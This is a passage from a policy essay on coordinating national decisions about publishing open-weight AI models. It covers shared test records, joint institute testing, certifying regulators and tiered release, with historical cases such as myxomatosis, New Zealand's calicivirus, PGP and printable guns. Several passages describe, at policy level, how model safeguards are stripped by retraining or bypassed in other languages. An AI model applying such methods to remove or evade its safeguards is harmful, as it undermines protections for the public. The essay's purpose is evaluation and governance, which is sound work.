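Several of these writers would accept approval before publication, or something close to it, above some level of danger, but none gives a score at which it should begin. Buytaert's first question suggests how to find one. Researchers could give the model to one group of untrained people and only the tools already available to another, then compare how many in each group complete harmless stand-ins for the steps of a biological attack. The difference would directly measure marginal risk. For the trial to be useful for open weights, testers would first have to remove the model's safeguards. Officials would still need to choose how large a difference to tolerate, and to do so before the first model exceeded it.

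His second question is harder for one government to satisfy. Suppose developers in five countries are each about to publish a model that could help start an epidemic. Each government asks whether blocking its own developer would reduce the danger, finds that four similar models are coming anyway, and allows the release. If all five governments decided together, blocking the models could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei similarly says that testing must include China, which he thinks may be possible for biological weapons because China would suffer from them too. Gomes opposes restricting access but wants safeguards built into AI processors and an international body with a role like the nuclear inspectorate's.

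So other countries' decisions become essential again for the few models that Buytaert would let a government block. Each government would need the others to promise to refuse the same models, and mutual recognition of approvals does not provide that promise.

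## The case for recognising test results or regulatory systems instead of releases

A government that does not treat another country's permission to publish weights as its own can still use the work behind that permission. It can accept the other country's test results and draw its own conclusions from them, much as drug regulators do with factory inspections. It can also join other governments in certifying countries whose regulators meet a common standard. Under either arrangement, governments could start cooperating before a developer publishes, when a refusal can still keep the weights private.

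### What a test record must contain

If A's authority tells B's authority only that a model "passed" its cyber tests, B's authority does not know how hard the testers tried or whether they tested the files that the developer later publishes. The table lists what A's authority would need to send, with invented examples.

| Entry | Example | Why B needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact files | Hashes of all 96 weight files | To confirm that the developer published the model A tested |
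| Ability tested | Breaking into hospital record systems, 20 tasks | A model that fails at one kind of attack may succeed at another |
| Effort | Ten attempts at each task, with web search and a debugger | Models succeed more often with more attempts and better tools |
| Altered versions | The same 20 tasks after retraining to remove refusals | Users can make the same changes |
| Testers and date | A's institute in March, with a review due in September | Testers may have conflicts of interest, and test methods improve |

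The amount of effort testers make can reverse a test's result. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one success. An attacker who can run a downloaded model all night can also make many attempts.

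Few developers report tests of altered versions. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported retraining it for harmful uses before release. Researchers who design protections against retraining often report that they withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack such protections, even the best last only several hundred steps of retraining. The two figures are hard to compare because one step can use many examples. Other researchers count tokens, computing power or effort, so two authorities could each run a sound test and be unable to compare the results. Time and money would probably be the most useful units for a government. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand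 steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A finding of danger is more useful to a foreign authority than a finding of safety. If authority A's testers get the model to break into a simulated hospital, they can send authority B the exact steps, and B can repeat the attack on the same model files. But if the attack fails, B learns only that those testers failed with the methods they used. B could therefore agree in advance to accept A's findings of danger but treat its findings of safety as evidence to weigh.

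B should also keep the right to run its own tests. Under the recognition schemes of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, countries may not repeat each other's tests. Trager and colleagues explain that this rule stops governments from making the process more burdensome or political. A similar rule would be a mistake for open weights, because a second team may find a danger that the first one missed.

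Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that even countries that distrust each other could cooperate on testing open-weight models, because anyone can repeat a test on published weights. They suggest that the United States and China begin with a technical working group and move towards shared standards for high-risk open models. The American government's AI testing centre has already examined DeepSeek's models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has assessed 15 open coding models. Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other, but other countries could expose a false accusation by running the test themselves. Before publication, though, a country has to trust another's record or get access to the unpublished files.

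### Joint testing by the national institutes

National AI institutes have begun working out how to make their results comparable. They formed an international network in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

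Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in the network's first joint exercise. They documented their methods, compared how differences in method affected the results, and helped debug each other's code. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). The network focused more on lessons about testing than on the model's scores.

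The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human reviewers. A model that refuses a request in English may comply in Telugu, so a country that accepts a foreign test needs to know which languages the test covered.

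In the third exercise, which ended in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The main aim was again to improve methods. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants, without the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries.

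The members have since agreed on some common methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of shared practices for automated tests, along with questions the members had not settled. The network's best-practice document of July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), cited by the abbreviation of the network's new name, covers how to run a test, track its results and find errors in it. None of this obliges members to accept each other's results, and the three exercises were not part of any decision about whether to release a model.

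### The November 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes taking this work further. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included staff from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as European academics. The report recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing models jointly, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends that test reports distinguish the harmful things a model can do from the risks that remain once its safeguards are working. What a model can do matters more for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

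The proposal does not mention recognising permission to publish. For open releases, it suggests publishing models in phases based on their abilities and risk of misuse, and keeping records of how people use and redistribute them. Large hosts could keep such records, but someone who copies the files to a private server has little reason to.

Few countries seem ready to recognise each other's results. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group used public information to assess 24 countries. Over half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test protocols. Fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing of models, and under 30 percent had them for a combined category of certificate recognition, dispute settlement and cross-border enforcement. The assessment measures published arrangements, so it may overrate governments that do not enforce all their rules.

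### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries by auditing their national regulators, which would continue to deal with their own companies. They base this on the bodies that audit countries' aviation and shipping rules, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which audits controls on money laundering. The auditors' findings matter because other governments act on them. For example, ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short of the shipping standards.

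To be certified, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations (a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Developers would have to follow guidance on sharing models, and regulators would control the export and copying of weights, so the common standard could limit open releases. Trager and colleagues do not settle how dangerous a model would have to be before a regulator must forbid its publication.

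This puts the most pressure on developers before they have a model to publish. Trager and colleagues explain that training takes far more computing power than running a finished model, and that a trained model is harder to contain. A developer in an uncertified country might be unable to buy chips or rent data centres from members. If it trained a model anyway and gave the weights away, customs officers would have no exports to stop.

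Members could still put pressure on the developer's government by barring goods whose supply chains contain AI from that country. Suppose country D sells the members $100 billion of cars a year and its AI companies earn $2 billion. The carmakers would have a strong reason to demand better AI regulation. But the members would have to give up the cars, so D might doubt they would carry out the threat.

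The ban would be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues compare the problem with certified timber, which auditors track from one certified company to the next because nobody can recognise it by sight. They say that digital goods can be equally hard to tell apart, but point to ways of marking ownership and showing that nobody has tampered with a file. Such marks help an honest company prove where its model came from, but don't help with a manufacturer that secretly runs an uncertified model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently, but an inspector generally needs access to the models, and a customs officer sees only the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to change to deal with it.

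Withdrawing a certificate would not recall published copies either. If a developer in D published a dangerous model and the organisation withdrew D's certificate the next day, members could stop buying D's cars, but the weights would still be on computers everywhere. D could then regain the certificate by tightening its rules, even if no copies had been removed.

Audits can change the rules that countries adopt. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they caution that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. An AI organisation would start from a low base, since Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found fairly stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of models in only five of the 24 countries they studied.

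Trager and colleagues also describe a practice that comes closer to what B wants when it fears a model. Some groups of countries that control sensitive exports have a "no undercut" policy, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another. An agreement on open weights could similarly require members to respect each other's refusals. This would prevent a developer from moving to another member after a refusal, but it would not bind countries outside the agreement. Including China and the United States may be more feasible than it looks, since Trager and colleagues suggest that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller groups from threatening them with open-source models.

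### One model and three countries

Suppose A, B and C sign an agreement that treats hosted models and published weights differently. A developer in A wants to sell a new model as a hosted service and later publish its weights.

A's authority approves the hosted version in March. B and C accept the approval, so the developer can sell the service there without another review. In May, B's testers find a way around the safeguards that gets the model to write working attack code. B suspends its recognition without A's consent, and the provider cuts off users in B that afternoon. People in A can still use the model to attack B, so B also asks the provider to fix the weakness for everyone. B restores its recognition after the fix.

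For the weights, B and C have agreed only to exchange test records and to receive 60 days' notice before publication. On 1 June A's authority sends them its record, which shows that the model completed two of the 20 hospital tasks after retraining. B and C may also send testers to a secure room at A's institute to work on the unpublished files. C's team retrains the model by another method, and it then completes nine of the 20. C objects and sends A the method.

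The agreement requires A to repeat C's test and answer in writing before it decides. If A finds the danger serious, it can forbid publication and let the hosted service continue. If the nine successes depend on flaws that software companies can repair, A can postpone publication until they do. If A concludes that C's simulated hospital was unrealistically easy to attack, it can allow publication on 31 July. C cannot veto that decision, but it will have had almost two months to warn its hospitals and can still forbid local companies to host the model.

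Suppose a developer in D, which has not signed the agreement, publishes a similar model on 10 July. The three members receive no notice and can't get the weights back, but they can download the files, divide the tests among themselves and warn their hospitals within days. The results should also affect whether A lets its own developer publish. If D's model completes eight of the 20 tasks, publishing A's model adds only one, so a refusal would achieve little on this measure. If D's model completes three, a refusal still keeps six tasks out of attackers' reach.

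During the 60-day wait, a developer may lose customers to a rival in D. Moonshot waited only eleven days between releasing K3 as a service and publishing its weights. Each additional person with access to unpublished weights also increases the chance of a leak, which is a reason for C's testers to visit A instead of receiving a copy. Trager and colleagues worry that international inspectors could spread a company's secrets, and they recommend the precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency takes with national intelligence, such as limiting access to a few staff and punishing breaches of confidentiality.

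### Release in tiers

A would have more ways to respond to C if it could choose something between full publication and refusal. Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers release a model more openly when they can better demonstrate its safety. They expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. If a leading model exceeds a danger threshold but is useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, under rules like those of the medical database UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't obtain the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

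They want AI institutes to develop the thresholds because formal standards bodies move slowly. The developer could then present a safety case, as Britain's institute proposes, containing precise claims about why the release is safe enough and evidence to support them. Foreign authorities would then have specific claims to check.

Limiting downloads to researchers can fail after one leak. Meta began giving its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the files publicly. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay on a server and the operator can end a user's access. Developers could also publish most of a model and keep some layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, at least in the small models studied so far. They add that researchers do not yet understand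 well how much of a larger model a developer would have to withhold.

Sandboxes would give governments another decision they could safely recognise. If A has checked a researcher's identity and purpose, B could accept that check and let the researcher use a sandbox in B. If A's checks turned out to be careless, B could stop accepting them and close those researchers' accounts.

### Whether this is still mutual recognition

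Most of this is arguably no longer mutual recognition. In the three-country example, B and C recognise A's approval of the hosted service, but for the weights they receive evidence and notice and decide for themselves, which is reliance. An agreement to accept each other's findings of danger as well would be mutual recognition of results. The American and European drug agreement has much the same scope.

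What an agreement is called matters less than what developers would gain from it. Manufacturers support recognition agreements because one inspection or certificate helps them reach several markets. A developer that publishes weights already reaches every country, so it would gain little from an agreement that adds foreign testers and a two-month wait.

Governments could make the arrangement more attractive by linking its two halves. A developer would get quick access to B and C for its hosted service if it notified them before publishing any weights. This would work only on developers with sales to lose, as would MacCarthy's plan to make testing a condition of entry to the American market. For a university or a company that only gives weights away, the home government would have to require the notice by law.

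## Earlier cases of organisms and files that spread beyond the country that allowed them

Governments have dealt before with releases of rabbit-killing viruses and computer files that other countries could not keep out. For organisms, they later wrote rules about consulting other countries, and some of those rules resemble the hypothetical agreement between A, B and C.

### Myxoma virus on a French estate

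In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired physician, injected two wild rabbits with myxoma virus on his estate at Maillebois, in north-western France. The virus causes myxomatosis, which at first killed nearly every European rabbit that caught it. Australia had released it against rabbits two years earlier with great success, but no French authority had approved its use. The virus came from a laboratory collection in Lausanne, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Armand-Delille reportedly expected the walls of his estate to contain it.

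Myxomatosis spread through western Europe and reached Britain in 1953, clearly because someone had introduced it on purpose. British officials fenced off the first outbreak, in Kent, and killed the rabbits inside the fence, but farmers were soon carrying sick rabbits to new areas. Britain lost an estimated 99 percent of its wild rabbits. In 1954 Parliament made it a crime to knowingly use infected rabbits to spread the disease, but by then the law could do little to stop it.

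People disagreed about whether this was a disaster. Cereal farmers harvested more, while breeders who kept rabbits for meat and fur lost their animals. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* notes that predators in Spain, notably the Iberian lynx, lost much of their food. A French court fined Armand-Delille in 1955, and admirers gave him a gold medal the next year.

This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since one man's optimism led him to make a decision that affected a whole continent. The argument about lenient approvals does not cover it, because Armand-Delille never asked for approval. Similarly, an agreement among authorities would not stop someone who already has a dangerous model's weights, perhaps by theft, from publishing them without seeking approval.

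The virus also changed after its release. Rabbits evolved some resistance, and milder strains of the virus spread. According to *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, a strain adapted to hares appeared in Spain in 2018, sharply reduced Iberian hare numbers, and has since caused an outbreak among brown hares in Austria. No test of the 1952 virus could have found this danger. An authority that tests a model before publication has a similar problem with copies altered later, except that people alter models deliberately and much faster than the virus changed.

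### New Zealand's refusal in 1997

New Zealand followed the proper procedure in refusing the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, then known there as rabbit calicivirus disease, but the virus was in the country within weeks. In October 1995, it had escaped to the Australian mainland from a quarantine station on Wardang Island, where Australian scientists were testing it.

New Zealand's government had helped pay for the Australian research on this virus since 1991/92 and had a right to all the results, according to *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), an official review by the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment. The government also had more than a year and a half of Australian experience to study. On 2 July 1997 P. J. O'Hara, the deputy director-general of agriculture, turned down an application to import the virus. He refused because officials poorly understood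 how the disease spread and doubted that it would control rabbits, and because he considered the applicants' plan for managing it inadequate. He did not think the risks to people or other species were in themselves reasons to refuse.

In August the agriculture ministry confirmed the virus in dead rabbits near Cromwell, in the South Island. The Otago Daily Times reported that week (*1997*) that ministry staff were already saying privately that they could not eradicate it. New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague* describes roadblocks across the lower South Island while farmers seemed to look on with quiet satisfaction. Horner, Pacciarini and colleagues (1998) noted in *Typing of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus from New Zealand wild rabbits* that most people assumed the virus had come from Australia, but in the official review the Commissioner could only blame "a person or persons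 unknown".

Many normally law-abiding farmers had passed the virus around before officials found it. The government had paid between 50 and 85 percent of the cost of controlling rabbits until the late 1970s, then phased the money out by 1995. In the worst-infested areas, 72 percent of farms were running cash deficits in 1991/92 and 28 percent were no longer viable. The Commissioner thinks the illegal import was "highly probable" in these conditions, because biosecurity laws largely depend on people's willingness to obey them.

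MacCarthy's argument for banning a dangerous model at home depends on ordinary businesses complying. In New Zealand, ordinary farm businesses broke the law because complying was ruining some of them. An American company that had to give up a cheap Chinese model would be under less pressure than those farmers, but the price difference would still give it a reason to break the law.

The case is also a problem for the proposal that countries share test results but decide separately. New Zealand did that, and the shared research did not keep the virus out. It may even have helped the farmers who spread it. In May 1996 an official advisory group sent an information kit to schools, libraries and the media. The Commissioner suspects that the kit changed few minds, but may have helped landowners judge the virus for themselves and choose to spread it. If A, B and C exchange a working method for making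 a model attack hospitals, they will have to guard it carefully.

Officials soon accepted the virus. Under New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* (1998), it counts as established in the country from 24 September 1997, twelve weeks after O'Hara's refusal. *Long term survival of New Zealand rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus* compared 38 samples and found signs of at least two introductions of the same Czech strain, probably one by farmers and a later one under government control. By 2005 someone had applied to register the virus as a product for infecting rabbits, according to New Zealand Gazette (2005). That June, according to Scoop's *SPCA Warns Of Calicivirus Threat* (2005), the animal welfare society SPCA warned that regional councils were planning new releases while pet and farmed rabbits were still dying from the first.

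The refusal was not necessarily a mistake. Once the virus had spread across the country, using more of it added little risk, so a cautious official could reasonably refuse it in July and allow it in September. O'Hara's doubts about its effectiveness also proved partly right. The virus greatly reduced rabbit numbers in many regions, but numbers in some areas then recovered as more rabbits developed protective antibodies, according to Landcare Research's *Evolution of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand*. *Detection of RNA of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus* (Zheng, Napier and colleagues, 2002) reports that numbers had by then returned to high levels in some places.

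An official reasons the same way when allowing a second open-weight model because an equally dangerous one is already public. The reasoning is sound each time, but it gives people who want a refused item a motive to release it first and ask for permission afterwards.

### Rules for organisms that spread

Under the European Union's Directive 2001/18, one member state can consent to the sale of a genetically modified organism, such as a crop, throughout the Union. The company applies to that state's authority, which has 90 days to assess the organism. If its report is favourable, the other members and the European Commission have 60 days to ask questions or object. If nobody objects, or the members settle their differences, the authority gives a consent that is valid for up to ten years. If an objection remains, the decision moves to the Union. The European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific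 opinion, and the member states vote. They often fail to reach the required majority for or against, which leaves the Commission to decide.

So governments have agreed to treat a foreign release approval as their own, which no country should do according to the argument against reciprocal acceptance. But they can object before the release, while an objection can still stop it. They also share a statute and a court, as they do for medicines. A member may provisionally ban an approved organism if new evidence shows a risk.

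Since 2015, an EU member has been able to forbid farmers to grow an approved genetically modified crop for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy, without claiming that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries soon banned such crops throughout their territory, and two more did so in part of theirs. The law also requires members that grow modified crops to prevent contamination of neighbours that forbid them, unless geography already prevents it. These bans work because crops grow in fields, which inspectors can visit. A ban on hosting a model works similarly on companies with large data centres.

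Outside the Union, the main treaty is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000. Under the protocol, the importing country must consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment. But if an organism released in country A may spread to country B by itself and do significant harm there, B cannot veto the release. Article 17 requires A to notify B as soon as it knows of the release and to consult B about a response. Article 16 requires A to take measures against unintended spread, including a risk assessment before the organism's first release. A supplementary agreement, in force since 2018, covers who must repair the damage.

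Publishing weights does not fit neatly into either category. It is intentional, since the developer wants people everywhere to have the file. Every country could veto a release if the law treated it as a shipment to every country, but if the law treated it as spread, B would be warned and consulted, roughly as in the three-country example. Governments accepted this weak right for organisms, which suggests that a stronger one for models would be hard to negotiate.

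The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grow a large share of the world's modified crops, have not joined the Protocol. It also covers only organisms altered by modern biotechnology, so it would not have applied to either rabbit virus.

ISPM 3, the international plant-health standard on biological control agents, covers unmodified organisms. It dates from 1995 and was revised in 2005. Under the standard, authorities should analyse the risks before they allow an import or release. It encourages them to tell neighbouring countries about planned releases that may affect them, but does not require those countries' consent.

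The cactus moth shows why countries would want to be warned of a neighbour's release. In 1957 entomologists released this South American insect on the Caribbean island of Nevis to clear prickly pear from pasture, as it had already done across vast areas of Australia. By 1989 it was in Florida, though it may have travelled there in shipments of ornamental plants. In 2006 it reached islands off Mexico, where prickly pear is a crop and many species grow wild. Mexico found the moth early and eradicated it. A warning is much more useful in a case like this than with published weights, because the neighbour can still destroy what arrives.

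### PGP and the export controls on encryption

The American government spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting messages. Others put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it.

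Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, the law allowed a printed book of PGP's source code to leave the United States but not a disk containing the same text. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a new version and rebuilt the program from it.

The controls did work on large companies. Netscape and Microsoft sold foreign customers browsers with 40-bit keys instead of the 128-bit keys available to Americans. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2^88 times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days. For much of the decade, then, the rule left law-abiding foreigners with weak protection, while anyone who looked for PGP could get strong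 encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using some of the weakened methods.

US officials dropped the main controls in January 2000 and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition had made the controls hard to defend. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so blocking American exports mostly moved sales to foreign suppliers. Buytaert's second question is whether blocking a release reduces the danger or only moves it elsewhere, and here the answer would clearly have been the latter.

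The courts were also becoming hostile to export controls on encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, though it later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

France once required permission to use strong encryption within its borders, but it loosened the rule in 1999 and let people use any encryption freely from 2004. Most governments now treat encryption as essential to banking and trade, although many police forces still want a way to read suspects' messages.

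PGP is therefore the best historical case for people who oppose waiting for foreign consent. If publishing it in 1991 had required every government's agreement, ordinary people might have waited many years for protection they now use daily. But the comparison with AI models is limited, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can hide behind PGP, but the program does not help him break into a hospital. A capable model can help him break in, and can also help the hospital. PGP's history shows that officials can overestimate a danger, but it is little help in judging whether they are overestimating the danger from AI models.

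### Printable guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. By then people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times, and they kept sharing copies elsewhere.

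Defense Distributed sued in 2015. It lost its early attempts to suspend the rule, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish. A group of American states then blocked the settlement in court. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, reports millions of downloads from the company's releases in 2012–2013 and 2018.

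The United States exempts published material from export control, but since 2021 a person has needed a licence to post files online if they are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun. Officials could therefore also change the exemption that has kept published weights outside export control. However, the gun rule has not removed the copies of gun files that already existed.

New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general had already threatened to sue the company that July. *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier*, by the gun-control group Everytown Law, describes similar laws and bills in other states. Because of the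 New Jersey law, Defense Distributed, the best-known publisher of the files, now screens its customers and excludes unlicensed residents of the state, though a determined resident can still find the files elsewhere.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. It declined to follow *Junger v. Daley* and held that code is not protected speech if it only makes a machine work and has no expressive use. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that the court created a test with five factors: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who they are, their purpose and any message it carries. The company lost because its complaint contained too few facts for the court to apply the test.

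The company argues in its petition that the ruling seriously reduces protection for computer code, while Bloomberg Law argues in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) that it improves technology companies' chances because the court accepted that some code is speech. Model weights would probably do worse under the court's test than encryption source code, because people cannot read weights. The case's docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and that, as of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

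Other countries never consented to this. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for making printed guns. In 2015 the Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime even to possess the design files. Some designs have come from outside America. In 2020 a designer in Germany helped publish the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun meant for people who cannot buy regulated gun parts. European police have seized copies, and fighters resisting Myanmar's military government have used it in battle. Whether its use in Myanmar is a harm or a benefit depends on one's view of the war.

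Countries with strict gun laws have shown no sign of officially accepting the files, which have circulated for more than thirteen years. They still refuse them because refusal does some good. A printed gun needs ammunition, which those countries control, and it can only shoot people near whoever holds it. Police in Japan can therefore protect people in Japan without any power over the American or German publisher. This supports refusing AI models at home, but not as protection against attacks from abroad, which cannot be carried out with a printed gun.

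### What a copy needs before it can do harm

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease was hard to stop because the virus made its own copies and one infected rabbit could start an outbreak. Mexico did eradicate the disease after it arrived in 1988, helped by having no native European rabbits to harbour it. Files, unlike the virus, need equipment before anyone can use them. PGP needed only an ordinary computer, but a gun file needs a printer, materials and ammunition, and a model the size of K3 needs a rack of expensive processors.

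New Zealand's two rabbit diseases suggest how much such needs can matter. The government had also refused applications in 1985 and 1992 to introduce myxoma virus, because the public objected to its cruelty and possible effects on native animals. Farmers wanted that virus too, yet New Zealand still has no myxomatosis. One likely reason is that an importer would also have had to bring in and establish the European rabbit flea to spread it, while the calicivirus spread without a flea. Farmers' finances and expectations had also changed by 1997, so the flea may not fully explain the difference.

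A large model likewise needs processors to run, so a refusal can be more effective than the ease of copying the file would suggest. But the need for hardware shrinks as models become cheaper to run, unlike the need for fleas, which stayed the same from year to year.
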